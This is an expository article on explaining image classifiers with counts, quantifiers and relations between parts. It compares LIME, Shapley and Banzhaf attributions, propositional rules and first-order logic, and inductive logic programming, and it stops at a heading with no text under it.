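# Explaining classifier decisions with counts, quantifiers and relations between parts

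## Classifiers, explanations and first-order logic

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. One way to explain why it put a picture in a particular class is with a short sentence about objects and their parts. "The picture shows a spider because the animal has eight legs" contains a count. "The bus is full because all seats are occupied" generalises over a set of seats. "The vessel is a teapot because the spout is right of the handle" relates two parts to each other. Most explanation software for images colours in the regions that contributed to the decision, without giving counts, generalisations or relations between parts.

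The spider comes from Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, who imagines a classifier for arthropods. A user wants to know why it labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle, and the reply is that the animal has eight legs where beetles have six. If the software only colours in the legs, that reason is lost: a beetle would have coloured legs too, and the viewer would still have to count. Colour over the seats of a bus can look much the same whether every seat has a passenger or one is free. The teapot comes from Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, who explained a neural network that separates teapots from vases. Handle and spout could both light up there without any sign that their arrangement made the difference. (The sentence holds only for teapots that face right in the picture, as its authors point out.)

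The complaint is more general than these three cases. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, list three kinds of information that highlighting loses: the value of a feature (highlighting an eye doesn't show whether it matters because it is wide open), the absence of something, and relations. For example, a house and a lighthouse might each have three windows, side by side in the house and on top of each other in the lighthouse. The arrangement distinguishes the two, but highlighting only marks the windows in both. Whether a reason is good also depends on the contrast class, the alternative that the explanation rules out. "Three windows" would be enough to distinguish the house from a windowless barn.

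### One decision or a whole class

For most of what follows, a classifier is a function *f* that takes an image *x* and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class. The class with the highest score is the decision. The function is usually a neural network with millions of parameters, so many explanation methods treat it as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs.

A local explanation concerns one decision, while a global explanation describes how the classifier treats a class in general. "The spout is right of the handle" can be a fine local explanation, but it is a poor global one because it fails for every teapot that faces left. A global explanation would be closer to Finzel and colleagues' description of the concept itself, in which a teapot has a spout, a handle and a lid, with the lid on top and the spout on the side. A feature that matters across a class may be irrelevant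 to a particular image, and vice versa, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) noted in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced what became one of the most popular local methods.

### How LIME finds the important regions

That method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It needs nothing from the classifier except its scores. The steps below use the default settings described in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021). The 2016 version differs in some details; for instance, it greys patches out.

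1. Divide the image into patches of similar colour, typically about a hundred.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, toss a coin for every patch: the patch either stays or gives way to a flat area of its own average colour.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for the class in question, say "spider".
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the patches that stayed on.

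With *d* patches, the linear model is

```
score ≈ β0 + β1·z1 + β2·z2 + … + βd·zd
```

where *zj* is 1 if patch *j* is on and 0 if it is off. The fit minimises the squared error over the copies, plus a small penalty on large coefficients, and copies that resemble the original get more weight. A copy with a tenth of its patches off has a weight of about 0.98, one with half of them off about 0.50, and one with nine tenths off about 0.02. LIME then highlights the patches with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

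Garreau and Mardaoui show that, if all copies have equal weight, then with enough copies βj approaches twice the difference between the average score when patch *j* is on and the average score overall. The coefficient is therefore an average over every combination of the other patches. A patch that is already one flat colour looks the same when it is off, so its coefficient can be near zero even if the classifier depends on it. When a classifier needs several patches together, each patch's coefficient shrinks as the number of required patches grows. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a detector that outputs 1 only when every pixel of some shape is bright. If the shape falls across *p* patches, each patch's coefficient is about 1/2^(p−1), which is one half for two patches and 1/128 for eight. Eight small, equal coefficients don't show that the detector needs all eight patches at once, and some pairs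 of rules with different quantifiers provably produce the same coefficients.

### Heatmaps and concept scores

LIME's coefficients are attributions, numbers that give each region's or feature's contribution to a decision. Other methods compute a number for each pixel and draw the result as a heatmap. Some use the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as the pixel changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead passes the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it so that the pixels' numbers add up to the score.

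This is often what a user needs. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing LIME's highlights, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible feature; afterwards 25 did. Highlighting a region worked well here because the classifier was relying on a region. But Ribeiro and colleagues also name a case that LIME cannot explain, a classifier that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", where no patch is responsible because the tone covers the whole image. Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, showing a photograph of a dog whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially alike. The heatmaps show where the evidence is but not how the network uses it.

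A concept score is a global measure of a named concept's influence on a classifier. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method in which a user collects example images of a concept such as "striped" and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activations they produce in one layer of the network, which gives a direction in activation space that stands for "striped". The concept score for zebras is the share of zebra images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". A concept score of 0.9 means that stripes push towards "zebra" in nine images out of ten. Named concepts are a better vocabulary than pixels, but TCAV still gives only one number for each concept. A high score for "leg" in the spider class would not show whether eight legs count for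 more than six.

### Surrogates, fidelity and faithfulness

LIME's linear model is a surrogate, a simpler model or rule that someone fits to reproduce a classifier's outputs, for one input and its neighbours or for many inputs. The logical rules in later sections are mostly surrogates too. The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, which *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines, for a surrogate *h*, a classifier *t* and a set of examples *E*, as

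```
fidelity = (number of examples in E on which h and t agree) / (number of examples in E)
```

Fidelity does not depend on the correct label, so if the classifier mistakes a beetle for a spider, a surrogate with perfect fidelity makes the same mistake.

Unlike fidelity, faithfulness is about whether the explanation names what the classifier relies on. For example, Miller's arthropod table has four types of animal, and spiders are the only type with eight legs and the only type without wings. Suppose a classifier outputs "spider" whenever there are no wings, regardless of the legs, and the surrogate is "spider if it has eight legs". On 100 clean pictures, 25 of each type, the two always agree, so fidelity is 1. If two of the spiders have lost a leg, fidelity drops to 0.98, which most people would still call excellent. Yet the explanation is wrong in all 100 cases. Counterfactual images,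 which each change a single thing, reveal the error. Erasing a spider's leg doesn't change the classifier's output, but painting on a pair of wings does.

Rudin gives a more serious example. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history and have no input for race. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate with a rule about race can match such a model's predictions fairly well, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model uses race directly. The literature uses terms loosely on this point. When Finzel and colleagues call their explanations faithful to the network's predictive outcomes, they mean fidelity in the sense above.

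### First-order logic, from the beginning

The spider, bus and teapot sentences all refer to things and to what is true of them. First-order logic is the standard formal language for such sentences, and we need only a little of it here.

First-order logic makes statements about objects. A predicate stands for a property of one object, as in Leg(y), or a relation between two or more, as in LeftOf(y, z). The letters *y* and *z* are variables, placeholders for any object. The connectives ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), ¬ ("not") and → ("if … then") build new statements from existing ones. The quantifier ∀y means "for every y", and ∃y means "there is a y". The sign = between two variables means that they stand for the same object.

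A formula is true or false only relative to a structure, which consists of a set of objects, the domain, and a list for each predicate of the objects it is true of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification* (2014) calls this a model, a word that already has another job in machine learning. Imagine a child's drawing with an animal *a*, a bus *b* that has three seats, and a vessel *t*. As a structure it looks like this:

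```
Objects:   a, l1, …, l8, b, s1, s2, s3, t, h, q
Leg:       l1, …, l8
Seat:      s1, s2, s3
Occupied:  s1, s2, s3
Handle:    h
Spout:     q
PartOf:    (l1,a), …, (l8,a), (s1,b), (s2,b), (s3,b), (h,t), (q,t)
LeftOf:    (h,q), (s1,s2), (s1,s3), (s2,s3), …
```

"Spider", "full" and "teapot" are deliberately missing because the explanations are meant to account for them. Computer vision has a very similar format, the scene graph. *Neural Motifs* (2017) defines it as a set of boxes in the image, a label for the object in each box, and labelled relations between pairs of objects.

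The teapot explanation is now a formula about an object *x*:

```
∃y ∃z ( Handle(y) ∧ PartOf(y,x) ∧ Spout(z) ∧ PartOf(z,x) ∧ LeftOf(y,z) )
```

It is true of *t*, with *h* for *y* and *q* for *z*. The bus explanation needs the other quantifier:

```
∀y ( (Seat(y) ∧ PartOf(y,x)) → Occupied(y) )
```

If ∧ replaced the arrow, the formula would require every object in the drawing, including the legs and the spout, to be an occupied seat of the bus. PartOf(y,x) restricts the claim to the seats of one bus, so an empty seat on a second bus would make no difference. The formula is true even of the teapot, which has no seats, so a usable rule for "full" must also require *x* to have a seat.

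For the spider, eight variables are necessary:

```
∃y1 … ∃y8 ( Leg(y1) ∧ PartOf(y1,x) ∧ … ∧ Leg(y8) ∧ PartOf(y8,x)
            ∧ y1≠y2 ∧ y1≠y3 ∧ … ∧ y7≠y8 )
```

The 28 inequalities at the end are needed because otherwise all eight variables could stand for the same leg, and the formula would be true of an object with only one leg. The formula means "at least eight legs", and "exactly eight" needs a further clause that there is no ninth leg. Logicians abbreviate the "at least eight" formula with a counting quantifier, ∃≥8 y (Leg(y) ∧ PartOf(y,x)).

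### First-order rules and propositional rules

A first-order rule puts a class on the left of an arrow and a formula of this kind on the right. Rabold and colleagues give one for a stack of blocks, here in the notation above:

```
Stack(x) ← PartOf(y,x) ∧ PartOf(z,x) ∧ On(z,y)
```

Variables that occur only on the right side of a rule have an implicit "there is". In *Learn to Explain Efficiently via Neural Logic Inductive Learning*, Yang and Song (2019) give a rule of the same form for photographs, under which an object is a person if it is inside a car and has clothing on it. Inductive logic programming is a technique for learning such rules from examples.

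A propositional rule has no variables and combines fixed yes-or-no features with "and", "or" and "not". Many well-known rule-based explainers produce only such rules. A newer paper, *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), tries several kinds of explanation side by side. It has multimodal language models justify image labels with free text, lists of features, if-then rules over feature values, or axioms in description logic, a family of languages that mostly lie inside first-order logic.

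For the teapot, the nearest propositional rule is "has a handle and has a spout". This rule is true of teapots facing either way. It is also true of a picture with a cup on one side and a watering can on the other, because it doesn't require the handle and spout to belong to the same object. Adding "spout right of handle" as a feature makes the rule work, but ten kinds of part and two relations, left-of and above, give 180 such features, and someone has to choose them in advance.

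"Has eight legs" can likewise be a single feature, as it effectively is in Miller's table. The counting then happens outside the rule, and in the logic "has eight legs" is no more related to "has six legs" than to "has wings". A rule that builds the count from simpler features, such as "leg in patch 1" and "leg in patch 2", has to list every way of choosing eight patches, which for 20 patches is 125,970 combinations.

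Variables let the formula with ∀ apply unchanged to buses with any number of seats. On a bus with 40 seats, it is true in exactly the same cases as the propositional rule "seat 1 is occupied and seat 2 is occupied and …", up to seat 40. Any first-order formula can be expanded like this once the objects are known and finite in number, so for a single picture the propositional rule is equivalent but longer. But the 40-seat rule leaves out the last seat on a bus with 41 and refers to seats that don't exist on a bus with 30.

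## Why a list of features cannot say "eight legs" or "all seats are occupied"

Lists of features have a more basic problem than the varying sizes of buses. An explanation states a count only if a different count would have led to a different explanation. We can test any format by working out the explanations of two classifiers that follow different rules, such as "at least one leg" and "all eight legs". If the explanations are identical, a reader can't tell from them which rule each classifier follows.

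Attributions fail this test for both counts and relations. Propositional rules do better because they can express any count over a fixed set of regions, though the rule is sometimes very long. However, no finite rule that names individual seats can express "all seats are occupied" for buses of every size.

### One eighth for every leg

Of all attributions, the Shapley value probably has the clearest justification. It comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among the players. Here the players are the eight legs of one spider. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, turn a decision into such a game by comparing the input with a baseline, which in this case can be the same picture with all the legs painted out. For any set *S* of legs, the value of the set is

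```
v(S) = f(picture with only the legs in S) − f(picture with no legs)
```

An attribution method gives each leg *i* a number φi. The Shapley value has four defining conditions, or axioms, which *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) lists:

- Efficiency: the numbers add up to the value of the full set of legs.
- Symmetry: two interchangeable legs get the same number.
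- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- Null player: a leg that never changes the score gets zero.

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that exactly one method satisfies all four. For *n* players it is

```
φi = sum over all sets S without i of
     |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ·  ( v(S with i added) − v(S) )
```

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains what the fraction means. If the legs appear in the picture one at a time, in random order, then φi is the average change in the score when leg *i* appears.

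Suppose three classifiers have the rules "at least one leg", "at least five legs" and "all eight legs", and each outputs 1 if its rule holds and 0 otherwise. As legs are added in any order, the score changes from 0 to 1 at the first leg for the first classifier, at the fifth for the second and at the eighth for the third. Each leg is equally likely to be in that position, so each leg gets 1/8 under all three rules. The axioms give the same answer without the formula, since they require the eight numbers to be equal and add up to 1.

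Shapley values give each leg 1/8 for any classifier that scores 0 with no legs and 1 with all eight and treats the legs alike, whether or not it uses a threshold. A classifier that adds 1/8 per leg therefore gets the same attributions as one that outputs 1 when the number of legs is even and above zero, and 0 otherwise. Any other attribution method that satisfies efficiency and symmetry gives the same result. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls attributions "a kind of forced linearization of the function", and a linear function that treats eight legs alike has only one weight to set.

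Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a different complaint in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They prove that, for any number of features, there are yes-or-no functions for which Shapley values mislead about the relative importance of features. In the spider example, the values are accurate, since every leg matters equally, but they leave out the threshold.

### What pairs and larger groups of legs add

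Using the Banzhaf value as the attribution distinguishes some counting rules, but not "some leg" (∃) from "every leg" (∀). This value drops the efficiency axiom and averages a leg's effect over all sets of the other legs, with equal weight for each set. For the rule "at least *k* of eight", it equals the number of ways to choose *k* − 1 of the other seven legs, divided by 128. LIME's coefficients approach the same value if all altered copies have equal weight. "At least five" therefore gets 35/128, but "at least one" and "all eight" both get 1/128.

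A better reply is to score pairs of legs as well. The interaction of two legs is the effect of adding both, minus the effects of adding each alone, averaged over subsets of the other six legs. The two averages in the table differ only in how they weight these subsets.

| Rule | Shapley value of a leg | Banzhaf value of a leg | Shapley interaction of a pair | Banzhaf interaction of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
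| At least one leg | 1/8 | 1/128 | −1/7 | −1/64 |
| At least two | 1/8 | 7/128 | 0 | −5/64 |
| At least four | 1/8 | 35/128 | 0 | −5/64 |
| At least five | 1/8 | 35/128 | 0 | 5/64 |
| All eight | 1/8 | 1/128 | 1/7 | 1/64 |

The Shapley interaction separates the two extremes but is zero for every threshold from two to seven. Patel and colleagues use rules of this kind to argue for the Banzhaf interaction instead. The table follows their definition, not the closed formula they print for this example, which puts the change of sign in the wrong place. A third index, from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), gives every pair 1/28 for all thresholds from two to eight.

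The two Banzhaf columns together identify the threshold, because each of the eight rules has its own combination of values. But a reader can look it up only if they already know that the rule is a threshold on eight interchangeable legs. Pairwise scores can also be useful without this lookup. In a film review containing the words "not a bad movie", Patel and colleagues found that "not" and "bad" each had little influence on a language model's verdict, while their interaction was strongly positive.

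An explanation can also score every group of legs. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) cites a proof that such scores, for "and" groups and "or" groups, can reproduce a model's output on all 2^n masked versions of an input with n features. With "and" groups alone, "at least five of eight legs" takes 93 terms: 56 groups of five legs with weight 1, 28 groups of six with weight −5, eight groups of seven with weight 15, and the group of all eight with weight −35. These terms add up to the right output for every set of legs, but none of them states that the threshold is five. "All eight" needs only one term, while thresholds in the middle need many. The same paper reports that most interactions in most deep networks are close to zero, so real lists may often be shorter.

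### Pictures that deletion never produces

Even the complete list of groups can't distinguish "exactly eight legs" from "at least eight legs". Deleting legs from a picture of a spider produces 256 versions, including the intact picture, with between zero and eight legs. Both rules output 1 for the intact picture and 0 for the other 255. The function *v* is therefore the same for both, and so is anything a method calculates from it. The two rules give different outputs only for pictures with nine or more legs, and making one from this picture requires adding a leg.

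Relations raise the same difficulty. Suppose one classifier outputs "teapot" when there is a spout and a handle, and another only when the spout is to the right of the handle. A picture that satisfies both rules has four versions to test, with both parts, only the spout, only the handle, or neither. Both classifiers output 1 for the first version and 0 for the rest. Spout and handle each get a Shapley value of 1/2 under either rule, and their interaction is 1. This interaction shows only that the classifier needs both parts, not that their arrangement matters.

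Rabold and colleagues object to highlighting for the same reason. To tell the two classifiers apart, one has to move parts of the image. Swapping the spout and the handle gives a picture in which both are present but the relation is false. Deleting parts never gives such a picture. Gradient-based heatmaps don't delete anything, so they might differ between the two classifiers, but they would still show only two bright spots.

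### Rules over a fixed list of regions

Propositional rules can combine their features, so the argument against attributions doesn't apply to them. Suppose software has marked twelve regions of a picture that might be legs, with one yes-or-no feature for each. A propositional rule can then express exactly "at least eight of the twelve are legs". Written as a plain list of alternatives, the rule starts "regions 1 to 8 are legs, or regions 1 to 7 and region 9 are legs, or …" and has 495 entries, one for each way of choosing eight regions from twelve.

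No list of this kind can be shorter. Suppose a picture has exactly eight regions that are legs. Some entry in the list must be true of it. If that entry left out one of the eight legs, it would still be true after that leg was deleted, even though the picture would then have only seven. So the entry has to require all eight, and every other choice of eight regions needs its own entry. The equivalent condition "every group of five regions contains a leg" gives an even longer list, because there are 792 groups of five of the 12 regions.

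A logician will object that nobody has to write a flat list. With auxiliary features that keep a running count, the rule becomes short. Let c(i, j) mean "at least *j* of the first *i* regions are legs". Then

```
c(i, j)  =  c(i−1, j)  or  ( c(i−1, j−1) and region i is a leg )
```

where c(i, 0) is always true, and c(0, j) is false for every *j* above zero. The feature c(12, 8) is the one we want, and it takes at most 96 such definitions. For the earlier case of eight legs among 20 patches, the figure is 160 instead of 125,970. A weighted sum is shorter still. A perceptron, in the definition that Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, use, outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. Here all the weights are 1 and the threshold is 8. Some rule-based explainers have a form of this kind, the M-of-N rule ("at least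 eight of these twelve"), which An, Lai and Han, in *Logic Rule Guided Attribution with Dynamic Ablation*, mention among the possible forms of explanation.

This objection is correct, so length is an argument only against plain lists. The short forms, I-of-N and M-of-N, work because they count. An M-of-N rule is in effect a counting quantifier whose domain is a fixed list of features. But these forms still depend on the fixed list. If the spider moves half a frame to the left, its legs are in other regions, and "region 5" means something different in the next picture.

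A finite rule that checks a fixed list of seats cannot define "full" for buses of every size. Suppose the rule uses only seats 1 to *m*. On a bus with *m* + 1 seats, all occupied, it has to output "full". If the passenger in the last seat gets up, none of the features in the rule change, so it still outputs "full", which is now wrong. The proof makes no assumption about the form of the rule, so using running counts or weighted sums doesn't help.

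A list can also handle this case if we set a maximum, say 100 seats, and give each number two features, "this seat exists" and "this seat has a passenger". The rule "for each number from 1 to 100, the seat doesn't exist or has a passenger" is then correct for every bus with up to 100 seats. Some maximum will be enough for any given camera, because its images have a finite number of pixels. The any-size argument therefore doesn't rule out a list for images of one format. It shows that the list, unlike the formula with ∀, depends on an arbitrary maximum that has nothing to do with what "full" means.

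### Adding the count as a ready-made feature

The simplest objection is that one could add the feature "has eight legs" or "has no free seat". Researchers in relational learning have done this systematically for decades and call it propositionalisation. It turns data about objects and their relations into a single table, with one row per example and one column per feature, so that ordinary learning programs can use it.

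*Propositionalization and Embeddings* (Lavrač, Škrlj and Robnik-Šikonja, 2020) surveys methods that build columns from an example's parts. Some construct columns of the form "there is a part such that …". Relaggs computes summaries over the parts. Cardinalization sets a threshold on the number of objects that satisfy a condition, and its variant Quantiles uses a relative number instead. With columns like these, a propositional rule can express "at least eight legs" or "all seats are occupied" in one condition. If a column holds the number of legs, the rule can also use the order of the numbers, such as eight being more than six.

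For the reader of a single explanation, there may then be no difference between the propositional rule and the first-order one. But someone still has to define the column, and its definition contains the quantifier. *Neural RELAGGS* (2022), for example, defines existential features by queries with variables, and mentions a variant that counts the answers to a query. Such counts need care because they depend on how the query is written. For an animal with eight legs, the query "a leg" has eight answers, but "a leg and another leg" has 56, since each of the eight can pair with any of the other seven.

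Columns also have to settle in advance which conditions must hold of the same object. Lavrač and colleagues illustrate this with toy trains. "Has a short car with a peaked roof" is one feature. "Has a short car and has a peaked-roof car" is a combination of two, and it is true of a train whose short car is flat and whose long car has the peaked roof. A learner with only the two separate columns can't reconstruct the first feature. In first-order logic the difference is whether the two conditions share a variable:

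```
∃y ( Car(y,x) ∧ Short(y) ∧ Peaked(y) )
∃y ( Car(y,x) ∧ Short(y) )  ∧  ∃z ( Car(z,x) ∧ Peaked(z) )
```

The number of possible columns grows quickly. Adding thresholds from one to twelve to the earlier 180 features for pairs of parts, as in "at least two windows above a door", gives 2,160 columns. A program that learns first-order rules has to search the same possibilities, but it can build the condition it needs during the search instead of needing a table that contains it from the start.

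*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) applies the idea to photographs. A detector proposes boxes around objects, and a second model scores each box and the whole image for named concepts such as "pelican". A linear layer then classifies the image using each concept's maximum score, total score or number of non-zero scores. On COCOLogic, a test whose ten classes, such as "Pair of Pets", are defined by logical rules about objects, this model reached 68.84% accuracy, compared with 58.84% for a model that used only whole-image concepts. Giving the whole-image model as many active concepts as the object-centric model raised its accuracy to only 60.01%.

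Those ten points are evidence for looking at objects, but not particularly for counting them. The explicit counts caused overfitting on COCOLogic and lowered accuracy. Accuracy also fell when the system used more than three boxes per image, probably because faulty or duplicate detections interfered with the rules that depend on numbers. The count also treats the whole image as one more box, so a photograph of two pelicans can get a pelican count of three. As the paper acknowledges, a summary doesn't record which object a concept belongs to. Keeping the boxes separate avoids this, but then the table needs a fixed maximum number of boxes and pads the empty places with zeros, much like the bus with 100 numbered seats.

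### When the classifier itself only adds up features

An explanation that states a count or a relation isn't necessarily better than a list of features, because the classifier may not use counts or relations.

The classifier that adds an eighth of a point for each leg has a Shapley value of 1/8 per leg, and adding up the values of the legs present gives its exact score for each of the 256 versions of the picture. The list of values therefore describes this classifier completely. If its threshold for "spider" is a score of 0.6, it accepts a picture with five legs. The surrogate "spider if there are at least eight legs" rejects that picture, so it is unfaithful even though it agrees with the classifier on every intact spider. Similarly, if a classifier responds to a spout and a handle anywhere in the picture, the propositional rule is faithful, while the relational rule wrongly implies that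 the arrangement of the parts affected the decision.

Given this objection, the expressiveness argument can show only that first-order descriptions are necessary for classifiers that use counts, quantifiers or relations. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network is one of them.

### Formulas that only look first-order

Several recent explainers output logical formulas, some with quantifiers, but do not describe the parts of an image in first-order logic. A reader can tell by checking what the variables stand for.

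*Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents VisionLogic, which produces rules such as "beak and claw implies bird". VisionLogic gives each neuron in the last layer of a network a threshold, which turns the neuron into a yes-or-no predicate of the image. A local explanation uses "and" to join the predicates that are true of one image. A global explanation uses "or" to join the combinations found in a class, and puts the quantifier "for all *x*" in front. To find out what a predicate stands for, the program replaces regions of an image with noise until the predicate turns false, and people then name what those regions have in common.

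The *x* in these rules is an image. There is no variable for a beak or a claw, so a rule can't require two claws, or require that the beak and claw belong to the same bird. A neuron might respond only to a pair of claws, but then the count is inside the predicate, as with a ready-made feature. The example is also shorter than the average explanation, which had 9.49 predicates per image and 567.40 per class for the network ResNet-50, and 53.58 per image and 1,226.54 per class for Swin Transformer.

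Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, start with named objects. Their program blurs the whole image, restores one object at a time, and looks for the smallest sets of objects that bring back at least 95% of the original score. For a living room, one such set might be window, sofa and rug. The explanation of an image joins these sets with "or", and a global explanation selects sets that cover many images. The formulas are monotone, meaning they contain no "not". They are based on the observation that a score typically rises as more of the image becomes visible. Monotone formulas are easy to read, but they cannot express "exactly two chairs" or "no free seat", because adding a third chair or an empty seat must make those statements false. "Wall and floor" was an explanation for both living rooms and dining rooms, so Vasu and colleagues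 also produce ordered lists in which the first matching set decides the class.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) does capture relations, but between numeric features. A logic solver receives the network as a set of equations, together with one input and the false claim that the network puts this input in a class other than the one it actually assigns. The solver finds a contradiction, and from the proof it extracts a more general formula that still contradicts the claim. Every input that satisfies this formula is certain to get the same class as the original input. In a network that predicts heart attacks, the formula can link a patient's age to their cholesterol level, which separate intervals for each feature can't do.

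This guarantee is much stronger than fidelity on a sample, but the formulas are long. On the heart data, they averaged 51 inequalities for most versions of the method. Exhaustive simplification brought one version down to 3.8, but took 16.77 seconds per input instead of 0.04. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to deeper networks in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, and say that the explanations remain large and complex. They accurately describe their encoding as quantifier-free first-order logic, but each variable stands for the value of one input feature. In an image, that value is the brightness of a pixel, and an inequality between two pixels doesn't express a relation between parts such as "the spout is right of the handle".

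FOIL is the most interesting lookalike, because it really is first-order logic with quantifiers. Arenas and colleagues designed it for questions about a model with yes-or-no features. The objects in its domain are all the inputs that the model could receive, including partial inputs with some features left open. One predicate, Pos, picks out the complete inputs that the model accepts, and a relation ⊆ holds when one input fills in gaps in another. In their example a bank's model has seven features, which makes 128 complete inputs and 2,187 in total. The question whether the model would ever give a loan to a married person without children is

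```
∃x ( Pos(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x )
```

where ⊥ marks an open feature, 0 means "no children" and 1 means "married". FOIL can also express that some features are a sufficient reason for a decision, so that the decision stays the same however one fills in the rest.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove in *EXPLAINER* that FOIL can't pick out the smallest possible sufficient reason, even for decision trees. Their successor language, ExplAIner, adds a relation that compares two partial inputs by how many features they fill in, which brings it close to counting legs. If a model has eight features, one for each leg, and follows the rule "at least five", a smallest sufficient reason for accepting the intact spider fixes exactly five legs. In general, the size of the reason equals the threshold, so it distinguishes between "at least k" rules that all give each leg the same Shapley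 value, 1/8. With the new relation, first-order logic can also state that any other set of at least as many legs would be sufficient.

But this counts positions in a list of eight features that somebody prepared for one picture. The quantifiers range over versions of that list, not over legs, so there is no way to state that one leg is longer than another, or that two of the eight belong to a different animal.

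## Learning a relational rule from a classifier's answers

A rule such as "the spout is right of the handle" needs variables that stand for parts. Inductive logic programming (ILP) searches for such rules automatically. An ILP system takes positive and negative examples, described as structures, and returns first-order rules that separate the two groups.

The standard illustration is older than the field. In 1970 Patrick Winston showed how a program could learn concepts such as "arch" from scenes made of toy blocks. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, use a version with three arches and three other structures. In each arch, two bricks support a wedge and don't touch each other. One of the other structures differs from an arch only because its bricks do touch. Winston's term for such an example was a near miss. Without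 it, "a wedge on two bricks" would separate the remaining five structures, and a learner would have no reason to mention the gap. With it, the rule has to include the gap:

```
Arch(x) ← PartOf(r,x) ∧ PartOf(p,x) ∧ PartOf(q,x)
          ∧ Wedge(r) ∧ Brick(p) ∧ Brick(q)
          ∧ Supports(p,r) ∧ Supports(q,r) ∧ Apart(p,q)
```

In another classic problem, Ryszard Michalski's trains, the task is to work out why some toy trains travel east and others west. The answer can depend on relations between wagons, such as a six-wheeled wagon coming before an open-topped one.

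### The ILP problem

ILP became a field of its own in 1991, when Stephen Muggleton gave it its name. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, define the most common version of the problem. The inputs are a set E⁺ of positive examples, a set E⁻ of negative examples, and background knowledge B. The system has to return a set of rules H, called a hypothesis, such that

```
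B ∪ H ⊨ e    for every e in E⁺    (H is complete)
B ∪ H ⊭ e    for every e in E⁻    (H is consistent)
```

where ⊨ means "logically implies". A hypothesis "covers" an example if it implies the example together with B. For the arches, B lists the blocks in each structure, their shapes, and which blocks support or touch each other. It can also contain general definitions, for example that *y* is right of *z* whenever *z* is left of *y*.

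Most systems use negation as failure, so they treat a statement as false when they can't derive it. If the description of a bus leaves out a passenger, for example, the system treats that passenger's seat as free.

### When the classifier supplies the labels

In most applications of ILP, the labels come from observations of the world. For instance, chemists measure which of two drugs is more active, and the rules should predict the activity of new drugs. To explain a classifier, one instead uses its output on each example as the label. An image *z* is a positive example if *f(z)* reaches some threshold θ, and a negative example otherwise.

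Explanation methods for tables of data also learn from a classifier's predictions instead of the true labels. The sample code in *ReasonX* (2026) trains a neural network on the true labels, collects its predictions, and trains a decision tree on them. *PREF-XAI* (2026) also replaces the original labels with a network's outputs before learning rules.

The result is a surrogate, and its accuracy on these examples is called its fidelity. Anyone with access to the classifier can also make new inputs and get them labelled, so examples are no longer scarce. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) uses a network as an oracle in this way. The network predicts which recipes a person prefers, and the ILP system ILASP learns a set of penalties that approximates the network's rankings, without access to the original training data.

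Rules learned from a dataset's annotations can look the same as rules learned from a classifier's answers, but they describe patterns in the annotations. Yang and Song learned rules like the one about a person in a car for 150 object classes, using labels from the annotations of a photograph collection. Their rules would explain a particular image classifier only if it happened to follow the same patterns.

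### Aleph: one rule at a time

Aleph, from 2001, is still among the most popular ILP systems. It builds a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Pick a positive example that no rule covers yet. If there is none, stop.
2. Build the most specific rule that covers this example, known as the bottom clause.
3. Search for a more general rule with the best score.
4. Add this rule to the hypothesis, remove the positive examples that it covers, and return to step 1.

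Cropper and Dumančić give a small example. Object *s1* is a red square and *s2* is a blue triangle. The background knowledge adds that squares are rectangles and rectangles are polygons. If *s1* is a positive example, the bottom clause collects everything that Aleph can derive about it:

```
Positive(x) ← Red(x) ∧ Square(x) ∧ Rectangle(x) ∧ Polygon(x)
```

Aleph can now ignore every rule that contains Blue(x), since no such rule covers *s1*. It starts from the rule with no conditions, which covers everything, and adds conditions from the bottom clause. A rule's default score is the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones.

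Suppose *s2* is the only negative example. The rule with no conditions then scores 1 − 1 = 0, while "red", "square", "rectangle" and "polygon" each score 1 as single conditions. "Polygon" scores 1 even though a triangle is a polygon, because the background knowledge lacks this fact and negation as failure therefore treats it as false. All four rules fit the data perfectly, so the order of the search determines which one the user sees.

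### Popper: learning from failed rules

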